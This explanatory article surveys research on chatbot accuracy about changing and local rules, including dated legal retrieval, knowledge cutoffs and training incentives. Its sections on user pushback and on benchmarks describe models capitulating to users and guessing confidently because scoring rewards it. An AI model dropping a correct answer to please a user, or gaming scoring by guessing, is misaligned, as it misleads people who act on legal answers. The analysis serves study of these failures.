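# How reliably chatbots answer questions about local and changing rules, and whether they hold a right answer when challenged

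## How a chatbot answers a question about a rule

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude answers written questions using a large language model, a statistical system that has learned from an enormous body of text which words tend to follow others. People ask chatbots about rules, such as what this year's tax allowance is, how much notice a landlord must give, whether a shed needs a permit, or when voter registration closes. These questions generally have a right answer because the rules have an official text, and a person who acts on a wrong answer can lose money or a home. It therefore matters how often a chatbot answers correctly and whether it keeps a right answer when the user disputes it, since a right answer dropped at the first objection is of little use.

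### Why rule questions are hard

The answer to a question about a rule depends on the date, the place and the person's circumstances, and users often leave some of these out. The answer is also often an exact figure, so a figure that is only close is still wrong.

Many rules are numbers that change on a schedule. One example in *norregel*, a test of language models on Norwegian law (Nicolaysen, 2026), is the country's National Insurance "basic amount". It has a different value for each year, so the question "What is the basic amount?" has no single answer without a date. Student-support rates also vary by year, and parliament sets tax rates annually.

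Other changes happen all at once. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam cut its 63 provinces to 34, abolished its 696 districts and replaced 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) describes how every postal address lost its district. An address that was correct on 30 June was out of date the next day, and nothing in its wording showed this. The paper uses the reform to test language models.

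The answer has to match the version of the rule in force, meaning the text that applied at the place and on the date the question concerns. This is not always the newest version; somebody disputing a 2023 tax bill, for example, needs the 2023 rates.

### Three ways to answer

A chatbot that answers from memory can consult no text except the conversation. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts its training text well, and if the model retains a rule at all, it does so as a tendency to produce certain words after others. It stores no dated copy of the statute. If the training text contained ten years of pages about the old rule and two months of pages about the new one, the model is more likely to produce the old wording.

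With open web search, the model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and the model reads them before it answers. In many products the model also decides whether to search. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) warns that the model may not notice that a question depends on time, in which case it answers from memory even though it could have searched.

The remaining way is to retrieve passages from a fixed official collection. Someone gathers the statutes beforehand, ideally every version with its dates. Software picks the passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model, which answers from them. If the versions are dated, the software can first read the date in the question and discard every version that did not apply then.

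That last step matters, as Phan and Nguyen found when they gave seven small models, none of which knew of the Vietnamese reform, passages from before and after it, side by side. Between 14 and 30 percent of the models' answers followed the pre-reform map, against 2 to 19 percent when they saw only the new passage. Dating each passage lowered the share by at most four percentage points. Five models that already knew of the reform, most of them larger commercial ones, did far better, with 0 to 5 percent of answers following the old map. So even with a good collection, it helps to remove superseded text before a weak model reads anything.

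### The knowledge cutoff

A chatbot that answers from memory is limited by its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Developers usually state this date, but it is less reliable than it looks.

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the distinction between a model's stated cutoff and its effective cutoff. Its example is a layperson who seeks tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023 whose knowledge of the tax code stops in 2022. To find the effective cutoff, Cheng and colleagues took monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from 2016 to 2023, and looked for the month whose text a model predicted best. The RedPajama models' training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the models predicted the 2019 versions best. Cheng and colleagues found that such gaps arise because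 new web crawls contain a good deal of old text and because the filters meant to remove duplicates miss copies that differ slightly, so old versions accumulate.

Later studies tested the models with questions instead. Pęzik and colleagues had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025, checked them by hand and kept 1,713. A model judge (a second language model that grades answers against a reference) scored each answer from 0 to 2, and the researchers looked for dates at which the scores dropped. Scores for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b dropped in September 2023, although OpenAI states a cutoff of July 2024. When asked, the model gave September 2021, so asking a chatbot is not a reliable way to find its cutoff. The average score for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 dropped twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, close to the stated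 cutoff of January 2025. Its knowledge of the almost two years between those drops was therefore patchy.

Current models' cutoffs are blurred in the same way. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) ask 200 multiple-choice questions for every month since January 2023, on economic policy, industries and markets in China and the United States, and fit a curve to each model's accuracy. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy reaches its low level in June 2026, its stated cutoff, but starts to decline in October 2025. OpenAI states a cutoff of February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's accuracy doesn't reach its low level until June. The date also varies by subject. For Haiku 5.5, it is March 2026 for market prices and August for economic policy and public affairs. The financial press covers these subjects daily, so models are probably less up to date on a municipal parking by-law.

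Developers are aware of the gap. As of April 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a "training data cutoff" of January 2026 and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of August 2025, the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page for ordinary users, gives only August 2025 for the same model and presents it as the end of the training data. By October, the overview listed a single date, June 2026, for all four current models and referred readers elsewhere for the two underlying dates.

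Even a model that has learned of a change may not use it. Phan and Nguyen tested 67 models and found that at least 20 had learned of the Vietnamese reform, meaning that they named the correct new province at least half the time when a question mentioned the reorganisation. When the question asked only which province an old address belongs to, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11 percent of answers. Adding "as of" and a recent month before the question led most of them to give the new province, some in 100 percent of answers. Putting today's date in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which come before the conversation) helped much less. With the date there and step-by-step reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68 to 100 percent of answers.

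The wording of the question may explain some of this. Phan and Nguyen concede that a user who names a district that no longer exists could be asking about the old map. That reading seems to explain the result for two of the Claude models. But two other models they checked still used the old map for many wards when the question gave the ward's current name and no abolished district.

### Kinds of wrong answer

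A wrong answer may be outdated, meaning it was right under an earlier version of the rule, or invented, meaning it was never right under any version. Readers cannot tell the two apart without the rule's history. Nicolaysen attaches to each question a dated list of the values its provision has had. An answer counts as correct if it matches the value on the stated date and as outdated if it matches an earlier one. A number that is not on the list is probably invented, but it could also be a very old value, because the lists do not go back to the beginning.

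A chatbot can answer with a real rule that applies somewhere else. Pęzik and colleagues found an example while testing Meta's Llama 3.1. The question was whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The answer relied on American standards, which were also out of date, and did not mention that the European Union had adopted exactly this value as its limit in February 2024.

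An incomplete answer omits a condition, an exception or a deadline that determines the outcome. The omission is easy to miss when checking the answer, because every sentence in it is true.

The model can also abstain, by declining to answer or replying "I don't know." This doesn't mislead the person, but it leaves their question unanswered.

### When the user objects

Pushback is a message in which the user disputes the model's answer. The user may give a reason, suggest another answer, or just ask "Are you sure?" Capitulation means giving up a right answer when the pushback offers no good reason to do so, while correction means replacing a wrong answer with the right one.

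A chatbot that abandons a right answer when challenged can look exactly like one that corrects a mistake. In both cases the user objects, and the model apologises and changes its answer. The user usually cannot tell which has happened, because they asked the question without knowing the answer.

### One email, in 2025 and in 2024

Section 574b of the German Civil Code illustrates the difficulty well because a small change to it took effect on a known day. German law allows a tenant to object to a landlord's termination of the lease if moving out would cause particular hardship. Until the end of 2024, the tenant had to object in writing, which in German law ordinarily means a document with a handwritten signature. The legal publisher Haufe explains that the Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act relaxed this requirement to text form on 1 January 2025. Text form requires only a legible declaration on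 a durable medium that names the person making it, so a tenant can now object by email.

The facts come from a set of German test questions in *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026). A landlord gives a tenant notice on 10 February 2025. The tenant cannot find another flat and emails the landlord on 20 February to object to the termination and explain the hardship. The landlord replies that the objection is invalid because no signed letter has arrived.

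The landlord is wrong. But suppose the tenant asks a model whose training data ends in the spring of 2024, and it answers from memory. The commentaries and advice pages it learned from call for a signed letter, so it will very likely reply that the email does not meet the requirement of written form, cite section 574b correctly, and explain competently how written form differs from text form. This answer would have been correct two months earlier, but it is now outdated, and a tenant who believes it may give up the flat.

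The tenant correctly replies that the law has changed and an email is now enough. The model apologises and corrects its answer.

In a variant of this case, the notice and the email both date from a year earlier, February 2024. The same model again rejects the email, this time correctly. The user, writing in 2025, sends exactly the same reply, that the law has changed and an email is now enough. The reply is true, but the law changed ten months after the tenant sent the email, so the change doesn't make that objection valid. A model that then accepts the email has capitulated, and the tenant may go to court relying on an objection that fails.

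The first answer and the user's reply are the same in both years, including any irritation or confidence in the reply, so the model cannot use tone to tell which case it is in. It needs the date of the email and the text of section 574b on that date. A model with the early cutoff has the date but lacks the text. If it agrees with the user about the 2025 email, it is right by luck, because the same readiness to agree makes it wrong about the 2024 email. If it keeps its first answer both times, it is right about the 2024 email but wrong about the 2025 one.

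Searching the web may or may not help, depending on which source the model finds. A lecture paper on the website of the German tenants' association (Deutscher Mieterbund, 2025) says that the text currently in force requires writing and that text form will suffice in future, which was correct when it was written. A December 2025 paper on the same site (Deutscher Mieterbund, 2025) lists text form among the changes that took effect in January 2025. A model that finds only the lecture paper gives the old rule and cites a respectable source for it. A model with both dated versions of the section could settle either case without relying on the user's word.

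A newer model can make the opposite mistake and tell the 2024 tenant that an email was fine. An answer that is right about the form of the objection can also leave out the deadline. The landlord may refuse to continue the tenancy if the tenant objects less than two months before it is due to end, so a tenant who is told only that an email is fine could still lose the flat.

Four views of the problem and its remedy follow. The first is that chatbots don't have the current law and need someone to supply it. The second blames training that rewards guessing and agreeing with users. The third is that changing an answer can be right, so a test that counts every change as a failure measures the wrong thing. The fourth is that chatbots should refer people to official sources.

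## The view that chatbots lack the law in force

People who hold this view think chatbots get rules wrong mostly because they don't have the right text. A model that has never been given a new rule can't state it, however well it reasons, and a model trained on six versions of a rule can't reliably recall which one applied in March 2019. Proponents expect a model to usually interpret the applicable text correctly when it is in the prompt. They therefore propose a dated collection of the law and software that searches it.

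Law changes enough for this to matter. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts against the statutes as they stood on 1 September 2026. In 50.7 percent of the decisions, at least one section the judges cited had since changed or disappeared. The share was 67.1 percent for the Supreme Court.

Those figures include decades of amendments, since the Supreme Court decisions go back to 1935. Citations to present law go out of date more slowly. The same researchers rechecked 3,729 questions they had written from the 2024 text of Thailand's Civil and Commercial Code, and found that 2.3 percent of the citations were out of date two years later. Tax figures can change much faster. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) lists France's standard rate of corporate income tax as 33⅓ percent in 2018, 31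 in 2019, 28 in 2020, 26.5 in 2021 and 25 from 2022. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for answering with retrieval.) So superseded text should explain a larger share of the errors about tax rates than of those about, say, contracts.

### The German questions

The most direct test comes from Prior and colleagues, who also supplied the case of the tenant's emailed objection. They took dated texts of six statutes, including the Civil Code, the Income Tax Act and the Federal Building Code, from the private website buzer.de because Germany has no official public, machine-readable database of past statutes.

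A program picked a section at random and two successive versions of it. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged whether the versions differed in substance, for example in a deadline, an amount or a requirement. If they did, it wrote a short case whose answer depended on the difference. This produced 697 questions with answers. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer reviewed them and kept 312. They rejected a question if the amendment had changed only the wording, both versions led to the same result, it combined several questions, or its answer contained legal errors.

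Of the 312 questions, 115 depend on an amendment that took effect after 1 November 2024. Prior and colleagues asked these of ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose training data ends before that date. Another 113 describe older events governed by an earlier version of a single section. The remaining 84 also describe older events but require the model to combine several sections, at least one of them in an earlier version. ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 answered both sets of questions about older events. Stronger models have since replaced all five.

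Each model answered in four settings: from memory, with web search, and with two kinds of dated retrieval that differ in how they find the relevant sections. In the web setting, the OpenAI and Anthropic models chose whether to search and what to search for. DeepSeek had no search tool, so a script ran a Google search and pasted the results into its prompt. The prompt for answering from memory told the model to rely only on the legal texts provided, although there were none, and to reply with a fixed sentence if the information was insufficient.

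A model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, compared each answer with the reference answer and gave it a mark from 0 to 1 on each of four criteria:

- whether the legal conclusion is right
- whether the reasoning that leads to it is right
- whether the answer identifies the necessary provisions
- whether it applies the right version of them

To check the judge, a legal expert independently marked 192 answers to 48 of the questions. The two agreed well overall, with a kappa of 0.75 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Agreement was highest for the conclusion, at 0.86, and lowest for the provisions, at 0.55, so the scores for the conclusion are more reliable than the scores for citing the right section.

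### How the date filter works

Dated retrieval works as follows, with the tenant's email of 20 February 2025 as the example.

1. A simple pattern-matching rule reads the question and extracts the date of the facts.
2. The software sets aside every version of every section that was not in force on that date. The old wording of section 574b, which required a signed letter, drops out here.
3. The model names the statute that governs the question, in this case the Civil Code.
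4. The system looks for the relevant sections among the versions that remain. One variant converts the question and each passage of law into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and takes the six passages closest to the question. The other variant shows the model the statute's table of contents and lets it choose.
5. The software places the full text of those sections in the prompt, and the model answers from it.

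The second step, the filter, matters most. When Prior and colleagues removed it for a subset of their questions, accuracy fell substantially, while the two ways of finding sections did about equally well on the questions about recent amendments. Successive versions of a section share nearly all their words, often differing by a single rate or threshold, so a search for similar text can't distinguish them. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) describes how legal AI systems without retrieval made up whole citations, while those with retrieval tend to cite real documents that are out of date or incomplete.

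A system for Chinese law uses the same idea but identifies the date more flexibly, with a language model instead of a fixed pattern. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) marked each article in 16 statutes with the dates between which it was valid. The language model works out the date from the question, and the software keeps only the articles valid on that date. Fan and colleagues had noticed that models with search tools rarely put a date in their queries, so they trained a small model on questions from many amendment periods until it learned to do so. This model beat the other systems they tried by 57.7 to 80.3 percent on temporal consistency.

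### Changes after the cutoff

The table gives the percentage of the 115 questions about recent amendments on which each model earned full marks in Prior and colleagues' test.

| Model and setting | Right outcome | Fully correct reasoning | Right version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, from memory | 40 | 0 | 14 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, web search | 47 | 3 | 17 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, dated retrieval by similarity | 83 | 50 | 75 |
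| ChatGPT-5.1, dated retrieval by table of contents | 83 | 46 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, from memory | 24 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, web search | 63 | 17 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, dated retrieval by similarity | 87 | 51 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, dated retrieval by table of contents | 83 | 50 | 71 |

ChatGPT-5.1 scored 40 percent on outcomes from memory, but many of the questions ask whether something was valid or lawful, and guessing would get about half of those right. A model also gets full credit for the outcome if it says the tenant's objection was valid for a reason unrelated to text form. None of ChatGPT-5.1's 115 answers had fully correct reasoning, and it never declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times, which lowers its outcome score but does less harm to a tenant than a confident wrong answer.

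With dated retrieval, both models reached the right outcome in 83 to 87 percent of cases. This is the best evidence for the view, because each model stayed the same and only the text it was given changed. In the reasoning column, only about half the answers were fully correct, but that is a strict standard. Many of the others were partly right, since the average mark with dated retrieval was between 0.78 and 0.88 on every criterion.

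Web search helped much less, and it hardly helped ChatGPT-5.1, raising the share of its answers that applied the right version from 14 to 17 percent. The model could choose whether to search, and the gain may have been small partly because it sometimes didn't.

### Old facts under today's law

A model can also go wrong by applying the current rule to an old event. In one of the German questions, the police stopped a driver on 3 March 2017 on suspicion of drunk driving. The officer ordered a blood sample without asking a judge, although one was available, which was unlawful at the time. Since 24 August 2017 the police have been able to order the sample themselves in such cases, so a model that applies today's section will answer that the officer acted lawfully.

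On the 113 single-section questions of this kind, dated retrieval again did best, though how much it helped depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome in 35 percent of cases from memory, 64 percent with web search and 79 to 81 percent with dated retrieval. ChatGPT-5.2 rose from 50 percent from memory to 73 percent with dated retrieval, but fell slightly to 47 percent with web search. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 37 percent from memory and only 44 to 50 percent even with the right versions to search. The gap between the models with dated retrieval suggests that missing text is not the whole problem.

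Web search did particularly badly on older events. Prior and colleagues divided the old cases, including those that need several sections, at 30 October 2014 and compared average outcome marks before and after that date. With web search, the more recent cases scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. No other setting showed a statistically significant difference. They attribute the gap under web search to search engines favouring recent pages, so that a question about 2009 brings up today's law. The web may also hold fewer pages about the law of 2009. Either way, a user with an old dispute can't rely on a search to find the rule that applied then.

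It is less clear whether models also favour recent law when they answer from memory. Fan and colleagues asked models to recite Chinese statutes as they stood in different years. Every model did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, near its training cutoff, and worse on older and newer ones. Nicolaysen (2026), in *Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model*, found 31 dated questions on which Google's Gemma 4 gave a value that took effect only after the date in question, while the Norwegian model built on it did not. But in the German test, models answering from memory did not score significantly higher on recent cases.

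### How much the version matters in ordinary disputes

The German reviewers kept only questions where the amendment changes the answer, so their results show what happens when the version of the law matters, but not how often it does. Akarajaradwong and colleagues come closer to showing how often, because their 1,670 cases are real disputes from three Thai courts, and they did not require that a later amendment change the result. But they selected hard cases, in which the court applied at least three substantive provisions.

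In a 2014 case, an insured woman died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The court rejected the claim because the 1999 section then in force did not list siblings among the heirs; a 2015 amendment added them. A model given the 1999 text reached the same result as the court, but the same model given the current text answered that the sister should receive the money.

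The researchers ran this comparison on every case with 13 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download). They gave each model only the sections the court had relied on, once as they stood on the day of the decision and once as they stand now. Three models acting as judges then marked the answers out of 10 using the Thai bar examiners' scheme. Using the current text lowered scores by an average of 0.25 points where parliament had amended a section and 0.79 where it had repealed one. Among amended sections, the drop was zero where only the wording had changed and 0.45 where the amendment had changed the rule that decided the question.

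Akarajaradwong and colleagues rightly call these effects "modest". On cases with amended sections, the models agreed with the court's verdict 57.6 percent of the time when given the current text and 59.2 percent when given the correct version. For repealed sections, the figures were 53.9 and 58.4 percent, respectively. Giving the models any legal text mattered more, adding 0.8 to 2.4 points. These results support the claim that models need to be given the law more strongly than the claim that the date of the text usually decides the case.

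The loss is more worrying than its size suggests, for two reasons. The models cited nearly the same sections whichever version they read, so a user who checked only the section number would not notice the error. The better models also lost more, up to 0.45 points on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law, probably because they base their answers more closely on the text they receive. Giving an undated collection to a strong model may therefore do more damage than giving it to a weak one.

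### Which models gain from search

A model that is given the court's own sections doesn't have to find them, so Akarajaradwong and colleagues also gave 33 models, including some of the strongest available in November 2026, a search tool that returned only law in force on the day of the decision. On 500 cases that they keep private, 27 models scored higher with the tool than from memory and six scored lower.

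The gains were largest for models that had little built-in knowledge of Thai law but searched often. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which made about 18 searches per case, rose from 3.79 points to 6.39, as high as when it received the court's sections directly. The six models that lost points are all small or specialised, and four of them never used the tool.

The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, had less to gain. It scored 7.40 from memory, 7.78 with search and 8.04 with the court's sections in its prompt. Supplying the right law therefore raised its score by 0.64 points, but left it almost two points short of full marks. Even with the right sections, the 13 commercial models in the test matched the court's verdict in 72 to 92 percent of their answers. For the strongest models on hard cases, then, most of the remaining shortfall is in applying the law to the facts.

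Most people, however, ask a chatbot for a rate, a threshold or a deadline rather than a decision in a Supreme Court case. The view that chatbots lack the law in force is much more accurate for questions like these.

### Looking up a figure in French tax law

Cymbler and colleagues tested eleven models on 209 questions, each about a figure in the French tax code on a stated date. An answer was correct only if it named the right article and gave the exact value. A program checked both, because a model used as a judge might use the wrong year's figure. The models averaged 3.0 percent from memory and 2.7 percent when given the right article in its current wording. With retrieval that accounted for the date, they averaged 98.3 percent, and each scored above 95 percent.

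Cymbler and colleagues explain that the first two figures are low by design. They discarded any question that one of the models answered from memory in four attempts, and any question whose answer still appeared in the current text, with one exception that they kept as a control. The figures therefore don't mean that chatbots get 97 percent of French tax questions wrong. The 98.3 percent is the informative number, because nothing in the selection made the questions easy for dated retrieval. The questions concern obscure allowances and tariffs, and the system had to find both the right article and the right version among more than 30,000 dated texts.

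It did so in a different order from the German system, first searching for the five most likely articles and then taking the version of each that was in force on the date in the question. Giving the models the right article directly raised the average only to 99.1 percent, so choosing the version was practically solved once the collection had dates.

The questions gave the system a good deal of help, because all of them state the date and 175 of the 209 give the article number. Somebody filling in a tax return probably wouldn't include those details, though a tax lawyer might.

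### Filtering by place

A chatbot can also give a current rule from the wrong place. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, tested two models on Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The 153 questions covered three income limits in each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, and each model answered every question twice from memory. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave another state's current limit both times on 10 questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 25. For infants in New Mexico, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol gave New York's limit of 405 percent of the poverty line.

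These counts leave out answers that also match one of the state's earlier limits or the same limit under another reporting convention. Without these exclusions, the counts would have been 37 and 47. Some remaining matches may be coincidences, since many states share the same number. Older evidence also suggests that what a model has learned depends on the place. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, set 100 everyday legal problems in Los Angeles, London and Sydney and found that models from late 2024 misdescribed the law at significantly different rates in the three cities.

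One remedy is to search only the law of the place in question. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, tested older models on unemployment insurance and found that retrieval from each state's own code helped, but the best model still answered only 68 percent of the questions correctly. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, then put 1,647 yes-or-no questions from the same material, each naming the state, to three specialised research tools. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50 percent. Two competing commercial products, Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, scored 58 and 64 percent, and STARA, a research system that some of the same researchers had helped to build, scored 83 percent.

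All three tools draw on the statutes of every state, so access to the text can't explain the difference. STARA differs from the other two partly because it attaches to each provision the definitions, cross-references and parent sections needed to understand it. A clause about "employers" is of little use without the section that defines an employer. Some of the remaining errors came from confusing related legal concepts or misreading exceptions, which filtering by place can't prevent.

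Some of STARA's apparent errors were provisions missing from the answer key, which came from a survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor. Afane and colleagues corrected the key, which raised STARA's score to 92 percent. They corrected it only where it disagreed with STARA, so the 92 percent is not comparable with the commercial tools' scores. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it.

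The German, French and Chinese systems filter national law by date, while STARA searches current state law. A tenant in an American city who has a dispute about last year's rent needs a system that filters state law by date and also covers the city's ordinances.

### What the filter needs from the user

The test questions include the date that a date filter needs, but a real tenant is more likely to ask, "Can I object to my landlord's notice by email?" The software can then assume that the question is about today, which will suit most users but mislead a tenant whose dispute began last year. Alternatively, the chatbot can ask for the date, which is safer but requires it to recognise that the date matters.

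A question may include dates without making clear which one determines the applicable law. The tenant's case has two, the date of the landlord's notice and the date of the email. If the law had changed between them, a program that used the notice date would have retrieved the wrong version. New laws also often contain transitional rules about existing contracts or pending cases, so finding the right date can take legal knowledge.

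Users may also name a city without knowing whether the city, the county or the state makes the rule. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues, 2026) notes that in the United States, rules from several of these levels of government can apply to the same question, and that it is often unclear which one controls. A chatbot that retrieves the right city's code may still give the wrong answer if state law overrides it.

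### Who keeps the collection

Somebody also has to build the collection and keep it up to date. This is fairly easy in France, where an official service supplies every version of each article with its dates. For American local law, Peskoff and colleagues found no central register of where each city or county publishes its code. Most codes are on commercial publishers' websites, which are designed for reading one page at a time. The researchers gathered 9,239 codes, about seven million pages, and used text-recognition software to make them searchable. Among other uses for the collection, they propose extracting the dates on which ordinances took effect, so a dated version of American local law is still some way off.

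Some figures are not in the statutes. Cymbler and colleagues left out four questions about a ceiling per square metre because the French administration adjusts it for inflation every year and publishes the result in its own guidance. A collection limited to the tax code would miss that figure, though it is the kind people ask about. Deleting repealed law from a collection is also a mistake. In the Thai results, the models' performance fell most when the section they needed was no longer there.

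### Questions that need several provisions

Retrieval is less effective when the answer depends on several sections. In one of the German questions, an auditor negligently approves faulty accounts in March 2020 and the company loses 1.2 million euros. The model must establish that the audit was compulsory, that the auditor breached his duties and that the company can claim damages. It must then apply the liability limit, which was one million euros at the time and is now 1.5 million for a company of this kind.

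On the 84 questions like this, Claude Opus 4.5 with dated retrieval still reached the right outcome in 74 to 79 percent of cases, but its reasoning was fully correct in only 29 to 37 percent. ChatGPT-5.2 reached the right outcome in 57 to 62 percent, with fully correct reasoning in 18 to 29 percent. Retrieval may cause some of the faulty reasoning, since the six closest passages may not include every section the case requires. With retrieval by similarity, ChatGPT-5.2 declined 20 of the 84 questions, more than in any other setting. The rest comes from difficulty fitting the provisions together, which more text doesn't solve.

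Missing text also can't explain why ChatGPT-5.1 answered all 115 questions about the recent amendments. It had no access to the new rules, but its prompt supplied a sentence to use when the information was insufficient.

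## The view that training rewards guessing and agreement

People who hold this view think ChatGPT-5.1 never declined a German question about recent amendments because its training did not reward admitting ignorance. Developers train a model to give answers that score well. A guess scores better than an admission of ignorance, and a reply that agrees with the user tends to please whoever grades it. If so, confident errors and giving up a right answer when challenged have the same cause, and the remedy is to change the scoring.

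Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make the fullest case that training rewards guessing. Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI. A model first learns to predict a vast body of text (pretraining), and developers then turn it into an assistant by rewarding some replies over others (post-training). Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces errors even if every sentence in the text is true, and that post-training fails to remove them because developers compete on tests that reward guessing.

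### Errors from error-free text

The argument about pretraining compares producing an answer with recognising one. In a task that Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid, a model has to tell true statements from the training text apart from an equal number of plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can attempt this, because it gives every statement a probability. It classifies a statement as valid if that probability is higher than one divided by the number of possible falsehoods.

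Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on how often the model will produce falsehoods:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

For a question about the fee for a shed permit, the ratio in brackets is tiny because there are two valid replies, the right amount and "I don't know", and hundreds of wrong amounts. The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it counts as valid and those statements' share of the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with such a gap could predict the text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

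The factor of two comes from how the list is built. A falsehood the model classifies as valid has a probability above the cutoff, so the model produces it more than twice as often as it appears in the list, where only half the entries are false. The model gives almost no probability to true statements it classifies as false. But a calibrated model must give the statements below the cutoff the same total probability they have in real text, so the rest of that probability goes to falsehoods.

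None of this makes chatbot errors inevitable. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" never makes an error, though it is a very poor model of language. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that accuracy will never reach 100 percent because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can always abstain.

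### Facts that appear only once

Recognising valid statements is hardest when the facts follow no pattern. Models rarely misspell words, because spelling has regularities to learn, but a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20 percent wrong.

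The reasoning uses an estimate devised by Alan Turing. In a large sample, the share of observations that occur exactly once is a good guide to the chance that the next observation will be new. A training text in which many facts appear only once is therefore likely to be missing many others.

Many local rules look like birthdays in this respect. A town's fee for a shed permit may appear on only one page of the council's website, in a schedule that the council replaces every year. A model can't infer it from the next town's fee or from last year's. A county's deadline for appealing a property valuation is similar if the county sets the date itself. National income tax rates, by contrast, appear on thousands of pages.

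The comparison is imperfect because local rules often follow patterns. Fees tend to be round numbers, state law may cap them, and a deadline that state law sets for every county will appear many times in training data. These patterns can help a model do better than the theorem suggests, but they can also make its errors more plausible, as when GPT-5.6 Sol gave New York's Medicaid limit for New Mexico.

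The theory also fits invented answers better than outdated ones. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier version of the framework, by Kalai and Vempala, has no notion of truth apart from the training documents. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia errs only if it produces statements that are not in Wikipedia, and a superseded rule that appears throughout the training text would count as a fact. The 2025 paper defines errors more broadly, but its theorems assume that the training text is valid, and it discusses false text only informally, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out". When a chatbot tells the tenant that an email is not enough, the error comes from such text, since the old requirement of a signed letter was common in the training text.

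### Why a guess pays

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain on questions it is likely to get wrong. Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. A model that abstains when unsure will score lower on such a test than an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

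Suppose a model's best guess at a permit fee has a 30 percent chance of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing scores 0.3 on average and answering "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing scores higher on average whenever it has any chance of being right. Asking "Which county do you live in?" also scores 0, though it is often the best reply to a question about a local rule.

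Now let a wrong answer cost t/(1−t) points, where t is a level of confidence chosen by whoever sets the test. A model with confidence c can expect

c − (1−c) × t/(1−t) = (c−t)/(1−t)

points from answering. This is positive only if c is greater than t, so answering pays only above that level of confidence. The table gives the expected score for a model that is 30 percent sure and for one that is 80 percent sure.

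| Confidence required (t) | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 30% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a cost of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

They propose scoring the established benchmarks this way and stating the threshold in the instructions, as some school examinations do. They think new tests of honesty would not be enough, because developers would keep competing on the old benchmarks. They also argue that giving a model a search tool does not remove the incentive to guess, since guessing is still rewarded whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

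Kalai and colleagues' framework evaluates an answer against the question alone, and they acknowledge that it can't handle a question whose meaning depends on something the user left out. This limitation matters a good deal for questions about rules, such as when a tenant asks about one without mentioning the year.

### Telling a model the penalty

The proposal assumes that a model can follow a scoring rule once it knows the rule, and most tests suggest that models do this badly. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told eleven leading models of the time that they could abstain and that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. On questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, the models typically abstained less than 1 percent of the time and got more than 10 percent wrong. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful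 to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 and found that the abstention rate barely changed. Telling the models to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer made no real difference.

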